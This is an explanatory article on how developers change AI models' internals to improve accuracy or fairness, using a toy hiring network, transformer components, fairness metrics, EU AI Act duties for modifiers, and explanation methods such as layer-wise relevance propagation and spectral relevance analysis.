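# Changing the inner workings of AI models to improve accuracy or fairness, and what developers must know to do it

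## Changing what a model is given and changing how it works

An artificial intelligence (AI) model turns an input, such as a job application, into an output, such as a score. Someone who wants a different output can change the input or change the model's internals, which are everything between the input and the output. Developers change the internals to make a model more accurate, or to remove an unfair difference in how it scores groups of people. This is difficult because no programmer wrote the internals line by line. They come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers who can look up every number inside a model may still not know what those numbers do.

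*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) uses a hiring example to distinguish the two kinds of change. An employer's AI system ranks applicants based on their résumés and test results, and a hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. April, an applicant who wants a better rank, can include information in her application that she knows to be influential. A developer can change how the system ranks everyone. The paper calls both of these interventions, meaning actions on a system to accomplish a goal. April makes an input intervention, which changes the information the system processes, while the developer makes an internal intervention, which changes how the system processes information. Internal interventions are largely exclusive to developers.

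April's option has become easy. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had three language models rewrite real résumés to suit real job postings, all from before ChatGPT. The study used the similarity between résumé and posting as a stand-in for an employer's screening software. One round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. A check against the original résumés flagged between 37 and 74 percent of the rewritten sentences as unsupported. Removing that content undid nearly all of the apparent gain in similarity, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places.

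Even the choice of AI writing tool can affect how a job application is scored. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. In the worst pairing, the difference in writing tools alone put about two of every 25 well-matched candidates behind weaker ones. The largest average advantage of any writing model shrank by almost three quarters when the scoring models were given the CV as well as the letter, so the tool matters much less when there is other evidence.

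None of this requires knowing how the screening system works internally. It also doesn't change the system, so the same application would still get the same score. Other applicants can drop in the ranking, because rankings are relative, but their scores don't change.

### Intervening among six abilities

Speith and colleagues discuss intervening as part of a proposal about what it means to understand an AI system. Understanding is hard to measure as a state of mind, so they describe it through six abilities that researchers can test: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing.

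The hiring manager needs only the first of these abilities to use the system. She has to recognize that the output ranks April tenth, for example. Assessing means judging whether an output is adequate. April would need this ability to find out whether a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or gender that should not drive a decision) influenced her rejection. Predicting means anticipating what the system will do. A job consultant who has seen many applications does this when telling April that she will rank well at this employer.

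Explaining means giving the causes of an output, or describing the system's parts and how they interact. If the hiring system is a decision tree, pointing to education as an influential feature partly explains a ranking. A complete explanation would also describe the tree's nodes and how they are organized. Designing a system requires even more, because the designer must specify which components it needs and how they work together. Someone who trains a large neural network is not designing it in this sense, because they do not specify how it works.

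The paper arranges the six as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top. Intervening and explaining share a level, since a person can know which part to change but be unable to put it into words, or explain a system well but lack the technical skill to alter it.

Predicting means reasoning forwards from the conditions to the likely result, while intervening means starting with the result you want and working backwards to the changes that would produce it. Speith and colleagues point to a 2014 study by Piltaver and colleagues that tested both abilities using decision trees. Participants had to derive a tree's output for a given input and identify which attribute values would have to change to alter a classification.

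The backward task usually requires more knowledge. Someone can learn to predict a system by watching many of its inputs and outputs, without knowing anything about the parts in between, but watching does not tell a developer which part to alter. Usually more than one change would produce the wanted result, and these changes can differ greatly in their other effects.

A developer who altered a model's internal numbers at random might make a good change by luck. Speith and colleagues address a similar worry about prediction, arguing that a lucky guess is not a prediction and that a range of counterfactual cases would expose it. Internal interventions can be tested in the same way, so a developer should try the change on people other than the one whose case prompted it.

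### A hiring network small enough to check by hand

A toy version of the hiring system shows why. It takes four numbers from each application: a skill score, the number of keywords that match the job posting, an employment gap (1 if there is one, 0 if not) and a missing certificate (1 if it is missing, 0 if the applicant holds it). It then computes:

h1 = skill + keywords

h2 = employment gap + missing certificate

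score = h1 − 3·h2

An applicant with a score of 6 or more passes.

This is a very small neural network. Its *weights* are the numbers that multiply each quantity on the way to the next step. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs. The weight from employment gap into h2 is 1, and the weight from h2 into the score is −3. An *activation* is a number that the network computes internally for one input, such as the value of h2 for April. The units h1 and h2 are *neurons*, and together they form a *layer*, a set of neurons at the same stage of the computation. A *component* is any part that researchers can examine or change on its own, such as a neuron or a whole layer.

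April has skill 7, one keyword, an employment gap and the certificate. Her h1 is 8, her h2 is 1, and her score is 8 − 3 = 5. Ben, another applicant, has skill 8, no keywords, no employment gap and no certificate. His h1, h2 and score are the same as April's, and both applicants fail.

We can also work backwards from the outcome we want, which is for April to pass. She needs one more point. She could get it in several ways, such as a higher skill score or a history without the gap, but the easiest is one more keyword. That raises her h1 to 9 and her score to 6, so she passes, and Ben's score doesn't change.

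Suppose the developer decides that an employment gap should not lower anyone's score by three points. The neuron h2 seems to cause the deduction, since it is active for April and has a negative weight into the score. The developer sets that weight to zero. April's score rises to 8, as intended, but Ben's score also rises to 8, so he now passes without a certificate.

A developer could instead set only the weight from employment gap into h2 to zero. April's h2 then falls to 0 and her score rises to 8. Ben's h2 stays at 1 because it came from his missing certificate, so his score stays at 5.

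| Change | April's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 (fails) | 5 (fails) |
| One more keyword in April's application | 6 (passes) | 5 (fails) |
| Weight from h2 into the score set to zero | 8 (passes) | 8 (passes) |
| Weight from employment gap into h2 set to zero | 8 (passes) | 5 (fails) |

April gets 8 from both of the developer's changes, so testing them on April alone would give the developer no reason to prefer one over the other. Testing them on Ben as well shows how they differ.

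April and Ben have the same two activations in the middle of the network, 8 and 1, even though their applications have little in common. Everything after that point depends only on those two values, so no change to the later weights can help April without helping Ben equally. The information that distinguishes them exists only on the way into h2, so any change meant to separate them has to act there.

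An extra keyword therefore affects one case, while a changed weight affects every later applicant whose application involves that weight. For example, removing the weight from employment gap to h2 adds three points for everyone with a gap and changes no one else's score. Because an internal change can affect so many people, making a good one depends on knowing which inputs feed into a component and with what weights. Knowing that h2 lowered April's score was not enough, because h2 also carried the certificate requirement.

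### The same parts in a language model

Large language models have the same kinds of parts, but far more of them, arranged in a design called the transformer. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced much of the vocabulary researchers now use to describe what happens next.

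Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. In small models it may hold hundreds of numbers per token, in large ones tens of thousands. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also known as a feed-forward network. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns the stream x into a new stream like this:

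x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Elhage and colleagues describe the blocks as "reading" from the stream, which means multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writing" to it, which means adding to it. What one layer writes therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier components added. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses how useful this is, because it lets a researcher split the model's prediction into the contributions of separate components.

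The attention block contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel. A head moves information from one token's stream to another's. In a résumé with the phrase "certificate expired", a head might move information about "certificate" to the stream for "expired", so that later layers can process the two together. MLPs process each token separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads as gathering relevant information across tokens, which MLPs then combine and refine.

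An MLP consists of neurons much like h2. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron by two weight vectors, one that determines what activates it and one that determines what it writes back to the stream. Each of the developer's two changes to the hiring network corresponds to changing one of these vectors. Zeroing the weight from h2 into the score changes what h2 writes, and zeroing the weight from employment gap changes what activates it. Real neurons also apply a non-linear function between these two steps. A common one replaces negative values with zero, which wouldn't change the results for April or Ben because their values are all positive.

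Large models also have a problem similar to h2's, in that a single neuron often activates for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding them as nearly perpendicular directions in activation space.

A *direction* is a vector in that space along which some property of the input varies. The hiring network's space has only two dimensions, so April's activations are the point (8, 1). More skill moves an applicant along the direction (1, 0). An employment gap and a missing certificate both move an applicant along (0, 1), so erasing that direction erases both properties. A space with thousands of dimensions has room to represent many more properties separately, but training may not separate them.

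The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies on a weak form of it. The paper assumes that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for changes along a direction to have predictable effects, but not that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model. This is a sensible assumption, and it leaves developers to check whether a usable direction exists for each concept.

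An instruction in a language model's prompt is an input intervention, even though it changes the model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that prompts change activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. April's keyword also changed an activation, raising h1 from 8 to 9. Both are input interventions because the change arrives through the input and the model processes it as it would any other input. An input intervention can also reach every case, for example when an employer attaches the same instruction to every application. An instruction to ignore gender could be used this way, but experiments are needed to show whether it works as well as an internal change.

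Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They compared examples in the prompt with steering, which means changing activations along a direction while the model runs. Let c be a concept that the output could reflect, such as a certain personality, c′ its absence, and x the prompt. By Bayes' rule:

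log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the starting odds of the concept, and the second is the evidence for it in the prompt. In their account, examples in the prompt add to the second term, while steering shifts the first by an amount that does not depend on the prompt. They fitted this model to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on five sets of questions about personality and outlook. On data left out of the fit, its predictions correlated with the language model's answer probabilities at 0.98. For behaviours as simple as yes-or-no answers, it seems fair to treat a prompt as evidence about the case at hand and steering as a bias across all cases.

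### Measuring accuracy and fairness

Whether an internal change is an improvement depends on what the developer measures. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and measuring it in hiring requires a trusted record of who could do the job. Fairness has several measures, which can give conflicting results.

The *selection-rate gap* is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision. If an employer invites 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the gap is 20 percentage points. Ogletree Deakins, a US employment law firm, describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ across groups in this way. A common yardstick is the four-fifths rule, which flags a procedure if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. Here it is 60 percent. (The federal guidelines behind such checks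 may not last much longer, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.)

The *error-rate gap* is the difference between two groups in how often the system makes a given mistake. If the system rejects 25 percent of the women who could do the job and 10 percent of the men who could, the gap is 15 percentage points. Selection rates don't measure whether decisions were right, so an employer could close the selection-rate gap by inviting more women at random and still turn away many of the most capable women.

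*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the subgroup for which the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct decisions in g / people in g)

Suppose a model decides correctly for 95 percent of 900 applicants in one group and 60 percent of 100 in another. Its average accuracy is 91.5 percent, but its worst-group accuracy is only 60 percent. Ordinary training tends to produce this pattern because it minimizes the average error, and large groups count more toward the average, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains. Researchers therefore often report both figures, as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) does.

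The groups need not be demographic. *Let Samples Speak* defines them by combining the correct answer with a misleading feature, so in the hiring case one group could be capable applicants with an employment gap. If most people with gaps in the training data were poor hires, the model may have learned to use the gap as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models can use race or gender in the same way, causing systematic errors for minority subgroups.

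An employment gap can also be a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Suppose more women than men in the applicant pool have taken time out of work, while missing certificates are equally common among both. The penalty for gaps then lowers the selection rate of women, even though gender appears nowhere in the network. Either of the developer's two changes removes that penalty, so a developer who compared only the selection rates of men and women might find both changes equally good. But if the job requires the certificate, one of the changes also wrongly passes people like Ben, and the developer would find that mistake only by checking accuracy among applicants without the certificate.

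## Who can make such changes and what they must know

Zeroing the weight from employment gap to h2 takes one line of code, but neither April nor the hiring manager could do it. They would need access to the weights, the skill to find the right one and the authority to change a system that ranks everyone. A developer at the company that built the system usually has all three. Other people may have only some of them, which is sometimes enough to make a change, so internal interventions are only "largely" exclusive to developers.

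### Access, skill and authority

Most methods for studying a model's internals require its weights and activations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that this restricts the methods to *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Concern about the most powerful models motivates much of this research, but companies often keep those models' weights private.

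An employer that downloads an open-weight model can record any activation and change any weight, so it is in practice a developer. But it usually doesn't get the training data, so it can't check whether the people with employment gaps in those data were poor hires.

A customer can change a model's weights without seeing them. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and some AI companies offer it as a service. The customer uploads the examples, and the company runs the training on its own servers. The customer can judge the change only by its effect on the model's outputs.

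Some changes take hardly any skill. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer whose HR department uses a vendor's configuration interface to adjust the scoring weights in a purchased job application screening system and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. With such an interface for the hiring network, HR staff could change the weight connecting h2 to the score from −3 to −2, or lower the pass mark from 6 to 5. Either change would let both April and Ben pass. Although the staff have the authority to help April, they lack the access they would need to help her alone.

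Published weights give developers access to a model's inner workings, but developers still need the skill to change them. Orgad and colleagues write that users of these methods must understand model internals deeply and know specialized software libraries. People outside the field often lack this expertise and rarely adopt the methods, especially when something simpler is available.

An outside auditor may have the access and skill to change a system but not the authority. Speith and colleagues describe an auditor, Sam, who checks whether the hiring system meets a chosen standard of fairness. Sam has to assess the statistics of the system's outputs and predict whether they will keep meeting the standard. If the system fails, a developer has to fix it.

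Authority also varies within an organization. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast a developer who wants to modify a model's parameters or training data with a domain expert who wants to enforce a safety constraint but has no authority to retrain the model. They criticize most explanation methods for revealing something about a model without specifying what people can modify, who may do it and under what constraints. For example, a chart could accurately show that the employment gap took three points off April's score, but the hiring manager wouldn't learn from it whether she may overrule the deduction, and the developer wouldn't learn which weight to change.

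Their survey suggests that this is a practical problem. Of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 38 percent had trouble integrating the explanations into their work. The sample is small, and the problem could be more common than this because people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

### Legal duties when modifying a model

In the European Union, a person who changes a model may also take on legal duties. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Under the text in force since the 2026 amendments, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its *provider* and takes over the duties from whoever put the system on the market.

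The original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant "targeted technical access", including for testing and validation. These duties reflect a modifier's need for both access and knowledge. However, the original provider keeps its trade secrets, and it need not cooperate if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

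None of this binds the makers of hiring systems yet. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses such as recruitment on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI embedded in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if the original provider made the change. Accuracy is one of these requirements, and Schnurr's example of a change that could affect compliance is retraining that alters accuracy for different subgroups.

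The law is less clear about routine maintenance. The retailer's HR department might regularly retrain its system on the last twelve months of applications, with performance shifting slightly between demographic groups, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version. Schnurr regards both cases as ambiguous, along with the adjusted scoring weights. Much depends on how broadly the provider described future changes in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe them broadly. (Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, the Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification.

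The test is different for *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models that companies build other products on. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidance of July 2025 says that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The new duties cover only the modification. For fine-tuning, the guidance sets the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

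Editing a few weights takes almost no compute, so it would fall far below that threshold. The same edit inside a hiring system could still be a substantial modification, because that depends on the edit's effect on compliance. A company can also become a provider without changing a model's internals. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs and a job description to a general-purpose system with a prepared prompt. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose.

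### What each person needs to know

In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik gives an account of what different people need to know about an AI system. Under Paul Humphreys's definition, which Zednik adopts, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". An element, such as a step in turning inputs into outputs, is epistemically relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, so the same system can be opaque to April and transparent to its developer.

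Zednik's example is software that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller has to know what format to use for a date of birth. The employee who approves loans has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, and a regulator has to find out whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk. Unlike these people, the engineers who maintain and improve the software need to know how it calculates risk, because they must "identify, characterize, and intervene on" the variables between its inputs and outputs.

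To say what kind of knowledge each person is after, Zednik borrows four questions from David Marr's work in cognitive science:

- *What* does the system do? The answer describes which output it gives for each input. The hiring network gives April's application a score of 5.
- *Why* does it do this? The answer is a regularity in the world that the system has picked up, such as a tendency for people with employment gaps in the training data to be poor hires.
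- *How* does it do this? The answer describes the steps in between, which here are h1 and h2.
- *Where* does this happen? The answer is the physical hardware that carries out the steps.

Zednik illustrates the difference between knowing what a network does and knowing why it does it with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It succeeded only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Someone who knew only what the network did would have trusted it. They would have had to look at the photographs to find out why it worked.

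How-questions matter most for internal interventions, since a developer who knows an intermediate step can change it. Where-questions matter less as long as most models run on standard chips, although Zednik mentions cases where they do matter, such as recovering data from a self-driving car after a fatal crash. AI researchers use *localization* to mean finding the components responsible for a behaviour. Localizing the penalty for employment gaps in h2 answers a how-question in Zednik's sense, whichever chip the network runs on.

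In a large network, developers can rarely answer how-questions by examining individual weights. Zednik notes that they often cannot know in advance whether changing one parameter will transform the system's behaviour or have no noticeable effect. The loan software might combine many facts about an applicant into a category that roughly corresponds to "foolhardy", and engineers would learn more from finding that category than from reading thousands of weights. The hiring network is unusual because it is small enough that its weights are the right elements to examine.

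Orgad and colleagues similarly match audiences to actions. Developers and researchers curate training data and remove or enhance specific behaviours, so they need analyses of individual training examples and methods for modifying behaviour. Deployment engineers need explanations of the model's errors to debug failures in a particular application. Domain experts check the model's reasoning against features they know from their field. End users need a rationale in ordinary terms to decide whether to trust or override an output. Policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole system to enforce compliance.

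Zednik groups the people who build a system and those who maintain it together as "creators". The newer list separates developers from deployment engineers. This fits current practice better because a company that deploys someone else's model often has no access to its internals.

### Four parts of a developer's knowledge

A developer who wants to stop the hiring network from penalizing employment gaps has to find out four things.

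To find which component carries the information about the gap, the developer can run April's application twice, once as it is and once with the gap removed. Her h2 falls from 1 to 0 and her h1 stays at 8, so h2 carries the information.

Developers must know whether the model's output depends on the information they find inside it, because a model can carry information it never uses. Suppose the network had a third neuron, h3, which was 1 for everyone with a gap but had a weight of zero into the score. Anyone reading h3 could tell who had a gap, but deleting it would change no one's score. Deleting h2 would change April's score, because h2's weight into the score is −3.

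In real networks this difference is easy to miss. Zednik describes a 2018 study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that evaluate nested sums such as (5−((2−3)+7)). They trained a second network, a *diagnostic classifier*, to read intermediate results from the first network's activations. Just after the 3, a network that works out each bracket separately should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The readings fitted the running total better. But Zednik points out that it isn't clear how anyone could use such readings to modify the network's behaviour. They are evidence of what information the network holds, but a developer also needs to know what happens when that information changes.

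The neuron h2 also carries the certificate requirement, as Ben's case showed. Later parts of a model can use a component's output in several ways, so the developer has to check what they do with it. In a language model, many later components can read the same part of the residual stream.

Developers must know which change yields the property they want. Setting the weight from employment gap into h2 to zero removes the penalty. Setting it to one third would leave a penalty of one point, so April would score 7 and Ben would stay at 5. Both changes avoid the side effect on Ben, but the developer can't tell from the network's weights which is better. That depends on whether employment gaps predict how well people do the job, which is a why-question. If the aim is to narrow the selection-rate gap between men and women, the developer also needs to know how many applicants of each gender have employment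 gaps.

### What inputs and outputs can reveal

A *model-agnostic* explanation method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any type of model. LIME, a common example, approximates a model near one case with a simple linear formula. For April, the formula would show that her employment gap lowered her score by three points. Another model-agnostic method looks for a counterfactual, such as the extra keyword that would let her pass. A *model-specific* method uses the internals of a particular type of model.

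To see what a model-agnostic method has to leave out, imagine a second hiring network that uses separate neurons for the gap and the certificate:

h1 = skill + keywords

h2 = employment gap

h3 = missing certificate

score = h1 − 3·h2 − 3·h3

This network gives every possible applicant the same score as the original one. April gets 8 − 3 = 5, and so does Ben. Testing inputs and outputs could never distinguish the two networks, but they respond differently to the same intervention. Setting the weight from h2 into the score to zero lets both April and Ben pass in the original network, but only April in the second.

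Model-agnostic methods can show that a score depends on an input, such as an applicant's employment gap, and can check whether a finished change had the intended effect across many applicants. They can't identify which component carries the information or what else uses that component. Kästner and Crook make this point about LIME and counterfactual explanations in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, and add that collecting many such explanations doesn't solve the problem.

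For example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when it had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this error, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the error easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

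A technique that uses a model's internals does not always reveal how to change them. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, for example, works backwards through a network's weights and activations, but usually produces a heatmap of the input. Zednik argues that developers can use heatmaps to decide what to change, but normally need other techniques to find out how to change it.

Bau and colleagues, in a study Zednik also discusses, obtained more of the knowledge developers need. In a network that generated pictures of churches, they looked for units linked to trees. Switching these units off removed trees from the pictures without spoiling the rest. The experiment gave evidence about which units carried information about trees, whether the output depended on those units, and whether changing them affected much else.

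### Retraining without knowing the components

Developers changed models long before anyone could find a neuron that responds to trees. They collected better data and retrained the model, which changed many weights at once. If retraining works, changing a model's inner workings doesn't seem to require any knowledge of its components.

This objection is correct but incomplete. Retraining is an internal intervention, and a developer can do it without looking at h2, but it requires other kinds of knowledge. As Zednik notes, developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the environment the model learns from. Someone who retrains a model therefore needs to understand its architecture, its data and its *objective*, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. They don't need to know what components emerge from training.

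The result of retraining depends heavily on the data. Suppose the developer retrains the hiring network on April's application alone, with a target score of 8. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, adjusts every weight that contributes to the error. It would reduce the weight from employment gap into h2, but also weaken the penalty from h2 into the score and increase the weight on skill. These changes would raise Ben's score as well.

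The developer could add Ben's application to the training data with a target of 5, but training on both cases still might not reduce the penalty for employment gaps. Raising the keywords-to-h1 weight from 1 to 4 would give April 7 + 4 − 3 = 8 and leave Ben at 5, which meets both targets exactly without changing the penalty. An applicant with a gap and no matching keywords would get the same score as before.

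The developer could discover this by testing the model on more applicants or by reading its weights. Adding a wide range of applicants to the training data would make such a solution less likely, if the developer knew which kinds were missing. Developers who retrain a model can therefore know much less about its components, but they must know its data. Experiments are needed to determine whether developers who also know the components make better changes.

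## Tracing a decision back through the network

To find which components produced a decision, developers can start at the output and work backwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a widely used method that Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. It divides the output score among the units in the layer before it, then divides each unit's share, called its *relevance*, among the units that feed into it, and so on down to the input.

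### Sharing out April's score

Each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If unit i has activation a_i and the weight w_ij connects it to unit j in the next layer, its contribution to j is z_ij = a_i · w_ij. The basic rule is:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, where z_j is the sum of all contributions to j

April's score is 5, to which h1 contributes 8 · 1 = 8 and h2 contributes 1 · (−3) = −3. So h1 receives 8/5 of the score, which is 8, and h2 receives −3/5 of it, which is −3.

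The next step divides these two amounts among the inputs. April's skill contributed 7 to h1 and her one keyword contributed 1, so they receive 7 and 1. The −3 goes entirely to her employment gap, since she has the certificate and that input contributed nothing. The same steps for Ben give different results:

| Applicant | Skill | Keywords | Employment gap | Missing certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
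| April | 7 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5 |

The shares add up to the score at every layer. Bach, Montavon and colleagues call this the conservation principle in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015). It lets a developer read each share as a number of points out of the final score.

The basic rule fails when contributions cancel. An applicant with skill 3, no keywords, a gap and the certificate has contributions of 3 and −3, so the rule divides by zero. In larger networks, contributions that almost cancel can produce enormous shares with opposite signs. The stabilized variant, known as the ε-rule, adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

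R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

This keeps the shares finite but breaks conservation. With ε = 1, April's h1 would get about 6.7 and her h2 −2.5, which add up to 4.2 instead of 5. Bach and colleagues still used the variant for one of their models because it gave the best heatmaps in their tests.

Another variant distributes positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, April's h1 gets 10 and her h2 gets −5. These also add up to 5, but deleting h2 would raise her score by only 3. Conservation alone therefore doesn't determine how much relevance a component should get.

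### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

Bach and colleagues used LRP to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes the statistics of many small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

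The network's overall mean average precision was 72 percent, compared with 60 percent for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.) On horses the two scored almost the same, with 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier, so the test results gave no reason to distrust the Fisher vector classifier.

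The heatmaps showed that the two classifiers relied on different parts of the horse photographs. The network's relevance was on the horses, but most of the Fisher vector classifier's was in the bottom-left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed it in years of using the benchmark. The tag worked as a shortcut on the test images because they had it too.

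The researchers checked this by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019; Lapuschkin earlier published as Bach) also reports the opposite test, in which adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the classifier label it a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show that the prediction depends on the tag. However, they change only the input, so they don't show which part of the classifier to change.

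The Fisher vector classifier also relied mainly on water to recognise boats, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network avoided these mistakes. It had learned what animals and vehicles look like from the larger ImageNet collection, and it did not split each image into fixed areas as the Fisher vector classifier did, which makes it easy to rely on one corner. If they are right, a developer could reduce the problem with more varied training data, without having to find the component responsible.

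### Finding recurring strategies

Nobody can inspect a heatmap for every image in a large dataset. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) instead averages the absolute relevance of each input over many cases to get one score per input. For April and Ben, the employment gap and the missing certificate would each score 1.5. That correctly ranks both above keywords, which would score 0.5, but it hides that each applicant lost points for only one of the two.

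Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, keeps such cases apart by clustering the heatmaps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size, which also speeds up the later steps.
3. Link each map to its most similar neighbours and group the maps using these links.
4. Decide how many groups there are, and have a person inspect them.

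Steps 3 and 4 rely on a result about graphs. Let W be the matrix of links between maps and D the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The matrix L = D − W has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group of maps. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse images, this produced four groups. The relevance was on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright tag in the other two, one of portrait photographs and one of landscape photographs. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differs between portrait and landscape photographs once the maps have the same shape.

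SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which people had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. Photographs had to be square, so the researchers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

In the hiring network, clustering would separate applicants who lost points for a gap from those who lost points for a certificate. Someone would still have to judge which deductions are mistakes. Clustering also needs enough similar cases to form a group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severely imbalanced groups. The imbalance matters because the people a shortcut harms are often a small minority.

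### Basketball players and skin colour

Skin colour is harder to find by comparing heatmaps than a tag in a corner, because it has no fixed position in a photograph. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, looked for such biases by choosing images for people to examine. They changed each image's pixels in small steps designed to make a ResNet-101, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, misclassify it. They called images that the model still classified correctly after ten steps *prototypes* of their class, and those it got wrong after one step *criticisms*, meaning poor examples of the class.

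In the basketball class, the share of images with at least one Black person or at least one white person differed greatly between the two sets:

| Basketball images | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The researchers then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The model labelled every picture with a Black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels. This supports the finding, although the researchers chose the pairs themselves and the photographs could differ in other ways.

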